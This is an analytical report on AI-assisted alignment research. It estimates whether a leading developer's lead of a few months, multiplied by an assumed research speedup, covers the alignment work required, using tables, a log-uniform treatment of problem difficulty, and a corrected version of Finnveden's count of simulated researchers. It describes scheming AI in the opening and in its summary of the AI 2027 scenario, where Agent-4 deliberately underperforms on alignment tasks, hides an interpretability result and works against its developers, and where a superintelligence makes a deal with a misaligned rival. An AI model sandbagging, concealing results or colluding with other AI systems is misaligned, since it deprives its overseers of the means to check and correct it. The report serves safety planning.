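# How the assumed alignment speedup changes whether a short AI lead is enough

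## Leads, speedups and the work to be done

Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to check whether they do. Chatbot users have probably seen some of the failures it addresses, such as a model flattering them (sycophancy), misleading them, or dropping its safety rules when a request is cleverly worded (a jailbreak). Public benchmarks already measure such failures, and AI systems already do some of the work of fixing them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents proposed training methods and data to reduce ten such failures. Their best methods outperformed the one-shot methods that 28 experienced researchers developed in up to eight hours.

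The harder part of the field concerns systems more capable than today's. The main worry is scheming, in which an AI covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, experiments on weaker models and probes of a model's internal states, because they can't settle the matter by deploying such a system and waiting to see whether it does serious harm. They then have to judge what the evidence implies about the more capable system. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy. Writing the code for an experiment is crisp because experts agree on whether it works, while judging what a body of indirect evidence implies is fuzzy because reasonable experts may disagree. Alignment research includes a good deal of both kinds of task, and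 AI may not speed them up equally.

### Why spend a lead on safety

A capability lead is the time competitors need to reach the leading developer's current level of AI capability. If the leader has a system in October that its nearest rival will match the following April, the lead is six months. The leader keeps that lead only if it moves as fast as its rivals will from the same point. It can also lose the lead immediately if a rival steals its model.

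Some planners want the leader to use this time for safety. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in the tenth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* that safety progress takes time, and that a developer that builds each generation of AI before it knows how to make that generation safe will eventually fail, perhaps with everyone's lives at stake. Having AI systems do the research helps a lot, because human alignment researchers are scarce and slow, but how much time the AIs have still matters.

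Carlsmith uses "burning a lead" to mean that one developer gets far enough ahead to slow down and work on safety without falling behind. A cautious company can do this without anyone else's agreement, but it has only as much time as its lead gives it, which might not be much if everyone is racing.

In a lead-based safety plan, the leading developer slows or stops capability work and uses its lead to work on safety. People who draw up such plans tend to treat them as a fallback for when several developers don't agree on a long pause. Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025), a playbook for an imaginary responsible developer, ranks such an agreed pause above every other outcome. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, which concentrates on what to do in a rush, calls buying more time "highly preferable".

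### The steps the plans have in common

The plans differ in detail but follow roughly the same course, which begins with the leader staying ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) opposes racing but gives two serious reasons for staying ahead: more advanced AI gives alignment researchers more powerful systems to study, and sufficiently capable AI can do alignment research itself. A developer that stopped too early would miss both benefits. Clymer adds that until AI makes AI software research about three times faster, the systems are probably too weak to pose extreme risks. Slowing down before then would reduce the developer's influence, investment and AI labour, and add little safety.

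The leader slows or stops capability work once its AIs are useful researchers and the next few steps in capability look dangerous. The timing is a matter of judgement. A 2026 distillation of the AI 2040 alignment roadmap summarises a plan for a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. The plan's default is to stop at the lowest level of general capability at which the AIs could take over AI research and technical safety work. Stopping later gives the leader more capable research assistants, and so more safety work per month, but those assistants are also more likely to be scheming and harder to contain if they are.

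The leader then turns its AIs to alignment while competitors get closer. In the process Bowkis and colleagues sketch, the AIs at first run experiments and build tests, while humans choose the directions and interpret the results. Over time the AIs propose directions and assemble more of the safety case, and the humans become more like a funding body reviewing a grant. Each generation of AI helps establish whether the next is safe.

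Before its rivals catch up, the leader has to move on, and in most of these plans it does so by a handoff, the point at which people trust AI systems to carry on alignment research without checking most of it. Some writers have a larger step in mind. Redwood Research uses "deferring to AIs" to mean that the AIs do virtually all the work of developing safe successors, and also manage outside dangers and make the strategic decisions. Kokotajlo's *Types of Handoff to AIs* (2026) separates leaving the decisions to AIs from trusting them, and compares the former to a child king with a grand vizier. The king's word is still law, but anyone trying to predict whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour should study the vizier. In principle a company could let its AIs decide nearly everything while guarding them so well that they could not seize power, though Kokotajlo finds that hard to imagine.

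After the handoff, the AIs will still need time to align their own successors while rivals keep advancing, so the pause in the roadmap uses most, but not all, of the lead. Redwood Research thinks a small or moderate remainder, such as one month, would probably be enough if the handoff went well. On that guess, a company with a six-month lead would have five months for research.

### Lead, multiplier and required work

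Whether a lead is long enough depends on its length, the alignment speedup and the required work. The alignment speedup, or multiplier, is how many times faster alignment research advances with AI help than without it. The required work is how much alignment research it takes to reach a stated goal at a stated level of risk. A short lead may be enough if the multiplier is large or the required work is small.

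This report measures the required work in baseline-years. One baseline-year is the progress the alignment field would make in a year without AI help. Calendar years would be a poor unit because the plan is to fit more research than usual into each one. A problem that would take the field five years unaided is five baseline-years of work, however quickly the AIs complete it.

Anyone estimating the required work also has to specify the goal. Becoming fairly confident that the next model is not scheming might take one amount of research, and making a handoff reasonable might take another. Finding a method that keeps working however capable the systems become might take much more. The estimate also depends on the accepted risk, because a company that insists on a 0.1% chance of disaster needs stronger evidence than one willing to accept 10%. Two people can therefore give very different estimates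 for "solving alignment" because they have different goals or levels of risk in mind.

The multiplier has a similar weakness, because "ten times faster" has no definite meaning without a baseline. Suppose the alignment field consists of 500 equally productive people in ten teams of 50, and that progress is proportional to the amount of work they do.

| Who becomes ten times as productive | Pace of the whole field, compared with no AI help |
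|---|---|
| One researcher | about 1.02x |
| One company's team of 50 | 1.9x |
| All 500 researchers | 10x |

All three rows could appear in a headline as a 10x speedup. In the middle row, the leader keeps its best AI to itself, so only its own team speeds up. On its own, that team now does in a year what the whole field used to do in a year, which is one baseline-year per year rather than ten.

The baseline date matters too. Greenblatt's *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* (2024) measures acceleration against researchers who have only the AI tools publicly available in January 2023. Clymer measures it against the systems of 2024. Both use "3x" to mark a stage in AI development, but if the tools of 2024 already helped researchers at all, Clymer's 3x is harder to reach.

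### Three things people call a 10x speedup

Even with the baseline fixed, we still have to specify what has become ten times faster. Suppose a small laboratory is developing a longer-lasting outdoor paint in ten-week rounds. The chemists spend a week designing a recipe, leave painted panels outside for eight weeks, then spend a week analysing the results and writing them up. They use what they learn in each round to decide what to try in the next.

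If the laboratory gets software that does the final week's work in half a day, that task becomes ten times faster. The whole round shrinks only from 50 working days to 45.5, so the laboratory gets through its rounds about 1.1 times as fast. The chemist who used to write the reports may feel that the work has sped up far more than that.

If the laboratory instead gets ten times as many chemists, it can test many recipes side by side, provided there is room to hang the panels. It would learn more from each round, though probably not ten times more, because several of the chemists will have the same idea. The paint also still needs its eight weeks outdoors, so even if the extra staff cut the two weeks of desk work to nothing, the rounds would come only 1.25 times as often.

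The laboratory progresses ten times as fast only if it finds in one year the paint that would otherwise have taken it ten. The alignment speedup measures this rate of progress, which is what matters for a lead-based plan. The labour multiplier measures growth in the quantity of research labour and can be far larger. The weeks the panels hang outside belong to the fixed share, the part of the research that AI does not make faster.

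People who study AI research draw the same distinction. Greenblatt defines a 3x labour acceleration as AI help that is as useful to a company as having its employees work three times faster. He guesses that this would speed up overall AI progress by about 1.6x, and that a 10x labour acceleration would speed it up by about 3.2x. The overall speedup is smaller because he assumes that software work accounts for only two fifths of AI progress, with the rest coming from more hardware, and that software work often has to wait for computing power to run experiments. Clymer's figure for a 3x labour acceleration is 1.5x. These are rough guesses about research that makes AI more capable, and they do not carry over directly to alignment, where the mix of inputs is different.

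Economists express the gap with an elasticity, the percentage by which output rises when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed. If research progress had an elasticity of one half with respect to labour, 100 times the labour would yield only 10 times the progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, stress that the elasticity need not stay constant. Labour can grow until something else becomes the bottleneck, such as computing power for experiments or the parts of research that humans must still do because AI agents do them badly.

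Extra labour also comes in more than one form. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D* imagines a company with 50 times less serial labour than a normal one (time for one piece of thinking to follow another), 5 times less parallel labour (people working side by side) and weaker staff. It guesses that the normal company would match the slow one's total progress in at most about a tenth of the time. The normal company has 250 times the labour before counting quality, yet the guess implies only that its progress is at least about ten times faster. The true factor might well be higher, but the labour figure can't be used as the speedup without estimating how labour turns into progress.

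A planner therefore needs to estimate how many times faster alignment research would progress with AI than the whole field would without it. Estimates vary widely, and 3x, 10x and 100x cover much of the range. Is a lead of a few months enough at each of these speedups? And when planners disagree about this, is it because they expect different speedups or because they disagree about how much work there is to do?

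## What a lead buys at 3x, 10x and 100x

In the simplest model, a lead is enough when

multiplier × lead ≥ required work

with the lead in years and the required work in baseline-years. At 10x, a leader with six months gets through 10 × 0.5 = 5 baseline-years of research before its rivals catch up. If its goal takes four baseline-years, it finishes with about five weeks to spare. If the goal takes six, it runs out of time. The calculations in this section are the report's own, and the numbers in them are illustrations rather than forecasts.

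*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* calls the model behind this formula "additive". In this model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, humans do some of it, AIs do more, and they succeed if the total is large enough. The multiplier is the rate at which that total grows, so a planner has to reduce it for any bottlenecks or diminishing returns before using it in the formula. If competitors speed up as well, the lead is shorter.

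Baseline-years of alignment research done during the lead:

| Lead | 3x | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.75 | 2.5 | 25 |
| 6 months | 1.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 12 months | 3 | 10 | 100 |

Three months at 100x yields more research than a year at 10x. The table is based on spending the whole lead on research, which is a little optimistic. A leader with a six-month lead that reserves one month for after the handoff gets only 1.25, 4.2 and 42 baseline-years of research at 3x, 10x and 100x. Reserving a month would take up a third of a three-month lead.

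A longer delay can also make up for a smaller speedup. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040. Over those thirteen and a half years, alignment research at 3x would make about 40 baseline-years of progress, not much less than the 50 it would make in a six-month lead at 100x.

Dividing the required work by the lead gives the break-even multiplier, the smallest speedup at which the lead is enough.

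| Required work | 3-month lead | 6-month lead | 12-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 baseline-years | 8x | 4x | 2x |
| 10 baseline-years | 40x | 20x | 10x |
| 50 baseline-years | 200x | 100x | 50x |

A plan's estimates of the work required and the lead available imply a minimum speedup. For example, anyone who thinks the goal takes ten baseline-years and that a six-month lead is enough must believe in a speedup of at least 20x.

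Work done before the pause also helps, because it leaves less to do. If the field finishes two of the ten baseline-years in advance, the break-even multiplier for six months falls from 20x to 16x. But people could also use the time to get better at directing the AIs. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* contrasts an additive picture with a "multiplicative" one, in which human experts become research managers and their AIs work like graduate students. With a six-month lead, raising the multiplier from 10x to 12x adds one baseline-year, or one year of the field's unaided research. At 100x, a 2% improvement adds the same amount. So the higher the expected multiplier, the stronger the case for spending the years before the pause on preparation, if preparation makes the AIs even slightly more productive.

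### Where the multiplier changes the answer

With a six-month lead, a planner who assumes a 3x speedup expects 1.5 baseline-years of progress, and one who assumes 100x expects 50. Both would conclude that the lead is enough for a goal that takes one baseline-year and too short for one that takes 200. They would disagree only if the goal takes between 1.5 and 50 baseline-years.

With a six-month lead, the choice between 3x and 100x matters only if alignment takes between 1.5 and 50 baseline-years of work, and plenty of serious estimates could fall in that range. The range is narrower when the multipliers are closer together. The choice between 3x and 10x matters only from 1.5 to 5 baseline-years, and the choice between 10x and 100x only from 5 to 50. These ranges scale with the lead, so the one for 3x and 100x runs from 0.75 to 25 baseline-years with a three-month lead and from 3 to 100 with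 a twelve-month lead.

The multiplier still has some effect outside the band. Below it, one baseline-year of work takes four months at 3x and less than four days at 100x, so the leader at 100x has nearly all its lead left for other things. Above the band, a faster leader gets further into the problem before it has to stop, which helps if a half-finished solution lowers the risk.

Overestimating the speedup or the lead tenfold leaves a planner as far short as underestimating the work tenfold. Suppose she needs 5 baseline-years of research and expects to get them from a six-month lead at 10x. She gets only half a baseline-year if the AIs don't speed up the research at all, or if rivals catch up after 18 days. If the speedup and the lead are as she expected but the goal takes 50 baseline-years, she again has a tenth of what she needs. Smaller errors multiply, so if she overestimates the speedup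 and the lead by a factor of 2.2 each and underestimates the work by the same factor, she also ends up with about a tenth of what she needs.

Planners are probably more prone to large errors about the speedup and the required work than about the lead. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* summarises a roadmap that allows for leads of 1 to 12 months, a factor of 12. The speedups considered here differ by a factor of 33, and estimates of the required work may well vary even more. A planner who can't say whether the goal takes 5 baseline-years or 500 will gain little from refining an estimate of the lead from five months to six.

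### From a verdict to a probability

Saying yes or no to whether a lead is enough requires a single figure for the work needed, and nobody has a reliable one. In an essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Cotton-Barratt contrasts jobs like giving every child a laptop, which is hard but possible to cost, with questions like how to build an economical fusion reactor, where we don't know even roughly how much effort is needed. He treats the second kind of problem as having a threshold, so that work achieves nothing until there is enough to solve the problem completely.

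Where the threshold lies is anyone's guess, so he suggests spreading the probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, between the least work that might plausibly be enough and the most that might be necessary. On this scale the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and each gets the same share of the probability. If *x* is the least, *y* the most and *z* the work actually done, then

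chance of success = log(*z*/*x*) / log(*y*/*x*)

For alignment, this section uses an illustrative range of 1 to 1,000 baseline-years, which is nobody's estimate. With *x* at 1 and *y* at 1,000, the top of the fraction is the base-10 logarithm of the work done and the bottom is 3.

| Six-month lead | 3x | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work done, in baseline-years | 1.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Base-10 logarithm of the work done | 0.18 | 0.70 | 1.70 |
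| Chance that it is enough (logarithm divided by 3) | 6% | 23% | 57% |

Within the range, each doubling of the work done adds about ten percentage points, whether it comes from doubling the multiplier or the lead. A twelve-month lead would give 16% at 3x, 33% at 10x and 67% at 100x.

These results depend heavily on the logarithmic scale. If the planner instead spread her probability evenly from 1 to 1,000 on an ordinary scale, she would put nine tenths of it above 100 baseline-years, and even a 100x speedup would give only a 5% chance that the lead is enough. An even spread is a poor way to represent having no opinion about the difficulty of alignment, because it assumes that alignment is probably very hard.

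Cotton-Barratt says an even logarithmic spread is never exactly right, but offers it as a crude approximation that is easy to work with. As a rough test, he says we don't know a quantity's order of magnitude if we give no tenfold range more than 30% of the probability. An even logarithmic spread from 1 to 1,000 gives each of its three tenfold ranges 33%, so it is slightly too narrow by that test.

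### What a narrower range does

Someone who knows more about the problem will use a narrower range, and the results then come closer to a plain verdict.

| Required work, in baseline-years | 3x | 10x | 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 6% | 23% | 57% |
| 1 to 10 | 18% | 70% | 100% |
| 10 to 100 | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

For the person in the second row, moving from 3x to 10x adds 52 percentage points. For the person in the third row, it adds nothing, but going on to 100x turns a hopeless plan into a fairly promising one. For the person in the last row, the speedup makes no difference, at least within these limits and for this goal. A planner who can't decide which of these three people is right should use the first row, which is the average of the other three. In that row, every increase in the multiplier helps a bit, but none is decisive.

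A higher multiplier helps even less when the range of possible difficulty is wider. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* (finm, 2024) uses the same even spread for all-or-nothing problems, as people often take alignment to be, and shows that the difference extra effort makes is inversely proportional to the width of the range on a logarithmic scale. With a range of 1 to 1,000 baseline-years, moving from 3x to 100x adds 51 percentage points to the chance that the lead is enough. With a range of 0.1 to 10,000, the chance is 24% at 3x, 34% at 10x and 54% at 100x, so the same move adds only 30 points.

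The main warning in finm's post is against using a single best guess. A planner whose best guess is 30 baseline-years would conclude that six months is certain to be enough at 100x and certain not to be at 10x, which overstates what the tenfold difference achieves. Cotton-Barratt, commenting on the post, points out that a single guess can also mislead in the other direction. The same planner would write off a 10x speedup, even though the problem might be easier than she thinks and the wide range gives her a 23% chance that six months is enough.

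Even a wide range of possible difficulty can have a definite minimum or maximum, though. Cotton-Barratt expects the approximation to fail, for example, when a task has an unknown part and a predictable part. Suppose alignment takes 10 baseline-years of routine testing and documentation, plus an unknown part that takes anywhere from 1 to 1,000. Six months at 3x or 10x then has no chance of being enough, because it is too short to finish the routine part. At 100x, the routine part lowers the chance only from 57% to 53%. He also considers a case where people know a slow method that is sure to work and hope to find a quicker one. If the slow method took 100 baseline-years, a leader with twelve months at 100x could use it, which would raise its chance from 67% to 100%.

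The chance of success also falls as the lead passes without a solution. Suppose a leader working at a steady 10x hasn't solved the problem by the halfway point. It then knows that the goal takes more than 2.5 baseline-years, so its chance of finishing in the remaining three months is log(5/2.5) / log(1,000/2.5), or about 12%, compared with 23% at the start. This assumes that the researchers would recognise a solution, which they might not in alignment because so much of the evidence is indirect. They could spend the remaining months on a problem they had already solved or, more dangerously, stop early because they wrongly believed they had solved it.

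### A multiplier that grows

So far the multiplier has stayed the same throughout the lead. AI systems have been improving quickly, and the speedup may well be much larger at the end of six months than at the beginning. If it rises exponentially from 3x to 100x, it doubles about every five weeks. Its average over the period is the rise divided by the natural logarithm of the ratio:

(100 − 3) / ln(100/3) = 97 / 3.51 ≈ 28

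Half a year at an average of 28x comes to about 14 baseline-years. Most of that arrives late.

| Month | Speedup at end of month | Baseline-years done in the month | Total so far | Chance that the total is enough (range 1 to 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5x | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0% |
| 2 | 10x | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0% |
| 3 | 17x | 1.1 | 2.0 | 10% |
| 4 | 31x | 2.0 | 4.0 | 20% |
| 5 | 56x | 3.5 | 7.5 | 29% |
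| 6 | 100x | 6.3 | 13.8 | 38% |

Half of the research happens in roughly the last five weeks. The first three months produce only two baseline-years of research, less than the fourth month and the first week or so of the fifth produce combined.

Two planners could agree on the starting and final speedup and still differ almost twofold about how much research gets done, because they assume different paths between the two. If the speedup rose from 3x to 100x in a straight line, the average would be about 52x and the total 26 baseline-years.

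Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) make a similar calculation for AI capabilities in *Takeoff Forecast*. They estimate how long humans alone would need to get from one level of AI to the next, then divide by a speedup that grows along the way. They start from AI that can do any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, which they assume arrives in March 2027. They guess that humans alone would need four years to get from there to AI that matches the best human researchers, with a 15% chance of needing no time at all. The speedup rises from 5x to 25x between those two levels. If the rise is exponential, the speedup averages about 12x, which shortens four years to about four months, close to the 0.3 years in their simulation.

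They estimate that the next step, to AI vastly better than any human researcher, would take 19 years of human-only work, with an 80% interval of 2.3 to 380 years. The speedup rises from 25x to 250x during this step. These figures are for research that makes AI more capable, not alignment research, but they show how uncertain the amount of work can be even for people willing to put a date on the result. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a later version of the forecast, predicts full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier version did, in large part because the project had come to expect smaller speedups before that point.

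### When to spend the lead

If the multiplier grows during the lead, the leader does the most research in the final months, which are also the months it is most likely to lose. If rivals arrive a month earlier than expected, a leader working at a constant speedup loses a sixth of its research, while one on the exponential path loses 6.3 of 13.8 baseline-years, or 46%. Its chance of success falls proportionally less, from 38% to 29% on the wide range, because each later baseline-year is less likely to be the one that solves the problem.

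Anyone proposing a lead-based plan also has to explain where the growth comes from, since the leader is supposed to have slowed or stopped its capability work. Some of it can come during the pause. In the roadmap, the leader learns to get better safety work out of its existing AIs and makes narrow improvements that don't raise their general abilities. A thirtyfold rise would probably depend mostly on more capable AI. If so, it has to happen before the pause, and the leader has to decide how capable to make its AI before pausing.

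Waiting doesn't shorten the six-month lead as long as the leader keeps up its pace. If it stops when the speedup is 3x, those six months yield 1.5 baseline-years of alignment work. Stopping halfway up the curve, at 17x, yields 8.7, and stopping at 100x yields 50. This is why the roadmap advises against stopping too early, and on these numbers alone a leader should wait as long as it can.

These numbers don't include the danger of reaching the larger speedups or any growth in the required work. An AI that speeds research up 100 times is presumably harder to align than one that speeds it up three times. Waiting for a larger speedup lets the lead cover more of the required work only if the speedup grows faster than that work. If both grow 33-fold, the leader needs as much time as before and has taken on more risk.

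The speedup may also stop rising before the AIs stop improving. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* reports an expectation that, beyond the planned stopping point, human understanding will hold the research back. Smarter AIs would have to wait until people understood their work well enough to trust it. If this capped the useful speedup at 20x, the six months of exponential growth would yield about 7 baseline-years instead of 14, and the leader would gain nothing by pausing at a level beyond 20x.

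A leader has an obvious reason to stop earlier than planned if its methods for containing untrusted AIs would fail before the planned stopping point. When the lead is short, however, accepting some of this danger probably reduces the overall risk, according to the roadmap. A leader with an unusually long lead has time to stop twice. If rivals advance mainly by using leaked or stolen models, their pace depends on the leader's own progress, so the leader loses almost none of its lead by slowing down early.

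Safety progress may instead slow down over the course of the pause. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long people now alive should want to wait for superintelligence, given that waiting makes it safer but some of them will die in the meantime. He expects safety to improve very rapidly for the first weeks or months after developers have a system capable enough to deploy, because researchers can then study that system and use it in their work. He expects progress to stay fast for perhaps another year, then slow as the easier problems run out. For many of the values he tries, the best course is to reach that level of capability quickly and then pause for months or a few years.

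Bostrom is describing how fast the risk falls, while a baseline-year measures how much research gets done. Both patterns could hold at once, because the AIs might do more research each month while each baseline-year of it removes less risk than the last. The difference matters most for the month that a leader reserves for after the handoff. If research output rises from 3x to 100x and every baseline-year is equally useful, reserving that month gives up nearly half of what the lead could have achieved. If useful progress followed the same curve in reverse, it would give up about 2%.

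## The view that a lead of months can be enough

If AI speeds up alignment research 100x, a six-month lead yields 50 years of research at the baseline pace, which could well be enough. A speedup that large is hard to believe. In 2023 Lukas Finnveden, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy but wrote in a personal capacity, gave a reason to take speedups of that size seriously by estimating how many AI researchers a developer could run on the machines it had used to train them.

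Training a large model takes so much computing power that the same machines can then run a huge number of copies of it. Finnveden therefore thought that before anyone has a broadly superhuman AI, developers would probably be able to run hundreds of thousands of AIs that are still weaker than humans overall, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. The weaker AIs should be easier to align, and developers are more likely to notice when something goes wrong with them. If these AIs can do alignment research, the leader can use them to work on alignment before it has to deal with the dangerous systems.

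The leader can start on this without having solved alignment. Its overseers have to recognise progress on pieces of the problem and dangerous behaviour, such as an attempt to hack the company's servers. A method that would fail on a superintelligence may still be good enough to align the next generation of AI, which can then help with the one after. The methods can also be slow and expensive, because a leader that has stopped racing can have people check the AIs' work laboriously. But they can't make the AIs much weaker, because the AIs would then be poor researchers.

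The research might also lengthen the lead. Finnveden suggests that the AIs could produce demonstrations of the danger, which might help persuade other companies or governments to slow down.

### Counting the researchers

Finnveden imagines a cautious coalition that keeps its lead of X months until going further would carry a significant risk of an AI takeover. It then puts all its effort into alignment until the others catch up.

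To work out what the coalition could do in one of those months, he starts with a quarter of the world's AI chips as of early 2023. Running for a year at half their capacity, they could train a model with about 11 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what a model has learned. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and producing one token takes roughly two calculations per parameter. At half capacity the chips manage about 5 × 10²⁰ calculations a second, so they could produce

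(5 × 10²⁰) / (2 × 11 trillion) ≈ 23 million tokens a second

Finnveden rounds this to 20 million when he describes the model but uses 23 million in his calculation.

He then assumes that 100 tokens do as much for alignment as a human researcher does in one second. A single stream produces about 50 tokens a second, but he splits the 100 tokens across ten parallel streams. Each stream produces its ten tokens in a fifth of a second, so the simulated researcher works five times as fast as a human. It also works 24 hours a day, while the human works eight, which triples its output to 15 months of human work in one month.

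To get the number of researchers, he divides the tokens by 100, which gives 230,000 seconds of research every second, and then divides by 15:

23,000,000 / 100 / 15 ≈ 15,000

Each month of lead is therefore worth 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months.

That last division contains a slip. The 15 includes the threefold gain from working around the clock, but the 230,000 doesn't, so he charges the AIs for their long hours without crediting them for the extra work. Counting the streams directly avoids the problem. Each simulated researcher uses ten streams of 50 tokens a second, or 500 tokens a second in total, and

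23,000,000 / 500 = 46,000

On Finnveden's own assumptions, a month of lead is equivalent to about 46,000 researchers working for 15 months. That is three times what he claimed, so his mistake understated his case.

He also considers a model trained with 1,000 times as much computing power, in four months instead of twelve. Some of the extra power goes into making the model larger, and a larger model needs more power to run, so the number of copies grows only with the square root of the training power, or about 32 times. Training in a third of the time takes three times as many chips, which can later run three times as many copies. Together these changes give roughly 100 times as many researchers, or 1.5 million by his count and 4.6 million by the corrected one, again working 15 months for each month of lead.

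### From researchers to a speedup

The alignment speedup depends on how much these researchers add to one another's work. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the field has 1,000 people without AI help.

| What extra researchers add | Speedup with 15,000 AI researchers | Speedup with 46,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15x | 15x |
| Progress grows with the square root of their number | 58x | 102x |
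| Twice the researchers make twice the progress | 225x | 690x |

In the first row, 1,000 of the AIs replace the human field and the rest duplicate their work. Research speeds up 15 times because the AIs think faster and work around the clock. In the last row, there are 15,000 researchers, 15 times as many as the field had, and each works 15 times as fast, so the speedup is 15 × 15 = 225.

The same scenario and inputs therefore support any speedup from 15x to 690x. Over six months, that range gives between 7.5 and 345 baseline-years. With 1.5 million researchers, the assumption in the last row would give a speedup of 22,500x and more than 11,000 baseline-years in six months, which is a good reason to doubt that progress grows in proportion to the number of researchers.

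The size of the field matters little to whether the lead is enough. If the field had 500 people, half the number assumed here, the speedups in the last row would double. But the field would also take twice as long to do any given job unaided, so the required work in baseline-years would double too, and the lead would be enough in the same cases.

The least certain input is the figure of 100 tokens, which Finnveden says he more or less made up. Working backwards from speedups of 3x, 10x and 100x shows how far off that figure could be.

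| Alignment speedup | Total tokens per second of human research, if extra researchers add fully | Tokens in sequence per second of human research, if they add nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 23,000 | 50 |
| 10x | 6,900 | 15 |
| 100x | 690 | 1.5 |

If each extra researcher contributes as much as the last, the coalition would get a 3x alignment speedup even if the AIs needed 230 times as many tokens as Finnveden guessed. It would get 100x if they needed nearly seven times as many. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it holds even if the guess is far too low.

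If extra researchers add nothing, the speedup depends only on how fast the AIs think. To reach 100x at 50 tokens a second, an AI would have to match a second of human research with one and a half tokens, or about one word. A planner who expects 100x, unlike one who expects 3x, therefore has to believe either that running huge numbers of AIs in parallel speeds up research a great deal, or that AIs will think much faster than Finnveden assumed.

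High token counts may also cause problems during development. A commenter on Finnveden's post argued that an AI needing more than 1,000 tokens for each second of human work would be much harder to develop, because it would have to run for 50,000 to a million tokens before its trainers could give it any feedback.

### Finnveden's own doubts

Finnveden doesn't recommend relying on any of this. He thinks automated research could save an otherwise hopeless situation, but he finds having to do it on a short deadline very scary and would much prefer a collective slowdown.

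His main doubt about the speedup is that human supervision may limit it. If the coalition's methods depend on people checking the AIs, research can go only as fast as a few slow humans can follow it, and adding another 30,000 AI researchers would not help. He imagines AIs that invent new programming languages and write huge programs in them, and a person who has to settle a dispute between AIs over whether one line opens a security hole.

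He also doubts that AIs will replace researchers as evenly as his model assumes. AIs' talents differ from ours, so they may take over some tasks long before others. And the coalition can use only the work it is confident it can get safely, which may be much less than it could actually get safely. How much it can use depends partly on how much alignment research people have done in advance.

The coalition could also lose some or all of its lead. If its technology were stolen, the lead would end, and the coalition would mainly have helped less careful developers build superintelligence sooner. It may not be able to keep the technology secret for long anyway, because it may have to pay for expensive training by selling access to its models, which is likely to reveal something about how they work. A real coalition would also become more cautious gradually, rather than race at full speed and then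 stop suddenly. If its rivals were less careful, its lead would be less than the original X months by the time it stopped.

The company then has to stop capability work. Doing so at the most valuable moment in its history would be an enormous commitment, and Finnveden thinks it could take a lot of support inside the organisation, promises made in advance or pressure from regulators. He finds it very easy to imagine well-meaning people getting the execution catastrophically wrong. No one knows whether the abilities that help with alignment will arrive before the dangerous ones. Finnveden expects superintelligence to be years or months away by the time AI speeds up alignment research more than threefold.

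### A two-month lead in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story in which a leader uses a short lead in roughly this way. The leader is OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and by 2027 its most dangerous rival is DeepCent, a fictional Chinese one. In September 2027, when DeepCent is two months behind, OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their best system, Agent-4, is working against them. Agent-4 does better on some alignment tasks when they add random noise to its workings, as if it had been using some of its intelligence to do those tasks badly.

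The story then splits into two endings. In one, OpenBrain keeps racing, with disastrous results. In the other, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to slow down.

In this slowdown ending, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside alignment researchers, which quintuples its expertise. They question isolated copies of Agent-4, which contradict one another because they can't coordinate their stories. They also discover that Agent-4 had mostly solved mechanistic interpretability, the problem of reading an AI's thoughts from its internal workings, and had hidden the solution. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in English. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but people can read its reasoning, so they would quickly notice any serious plotting.

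Being able to read the reasoning also helps the researchers learn from each attempt. They try different training methods, read each resulting model's reasoning, and compare it with the Spec, OpenBrain's written description of the goals and rules its AIs should follow. By January 2028 they have Safer-2, which is both readable and aligned. Safer-2 is already working on Safer-3, whose reasoning it can follow but humans can't. By April the chain of models has reached Safer-4, a superintelligence.

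The lead gives researchers time to develop a method for aligning one generation of AI and a way for that generation to supervise the next. But when Safer-4 arrives, the human researchers still disagree about whether it is really aligned, because AIs wrote most of the tests and most of the safety case. Some of the researchers beg for more time, but DeepCent is too close behind for them to get it.

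DeepCent catches up in December, a month before Safer-2 is ready. OpenBrain survives this because it has large advantages besides its two-month lead. The US government effectively shuts down the next five American AI projects and has them sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. American cyberattacks, and the precautions DeepCent has to take against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25%, and later by 40%. A company with only a two-month lead would have faced an equal rival before it had an aligned system.

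OpenBrain's research doesn't make DeepCent's AI safe either. Under pressure to keep up, DeepCent settles for an alignment method that only sounds promising, and its AI is completely misaligned. Safer-4 eventually makes a deal with that AI, giving it a share of the resources in space. A plan that relies on a lead can therefore succeed in aligning the leader's AI and still leave the world with a rival's misaligned superintelligence.

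### Progress in algorithms and progress in alignment

Kokotajlo and colleagues attach a multiplier to most of the AIs in the story.

| Date in the story | AI | Speedup of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Agent-1 | 1.5x |
| January 2027 | Agent-2 | 3x |
| March 2027 | Agent-3 | 4x |
| June 2027 | Agent-3 | 10x |
| August 2027 | OpenBrain's AIs | 25x |
| September 2027 | Agent-4 | 50x |
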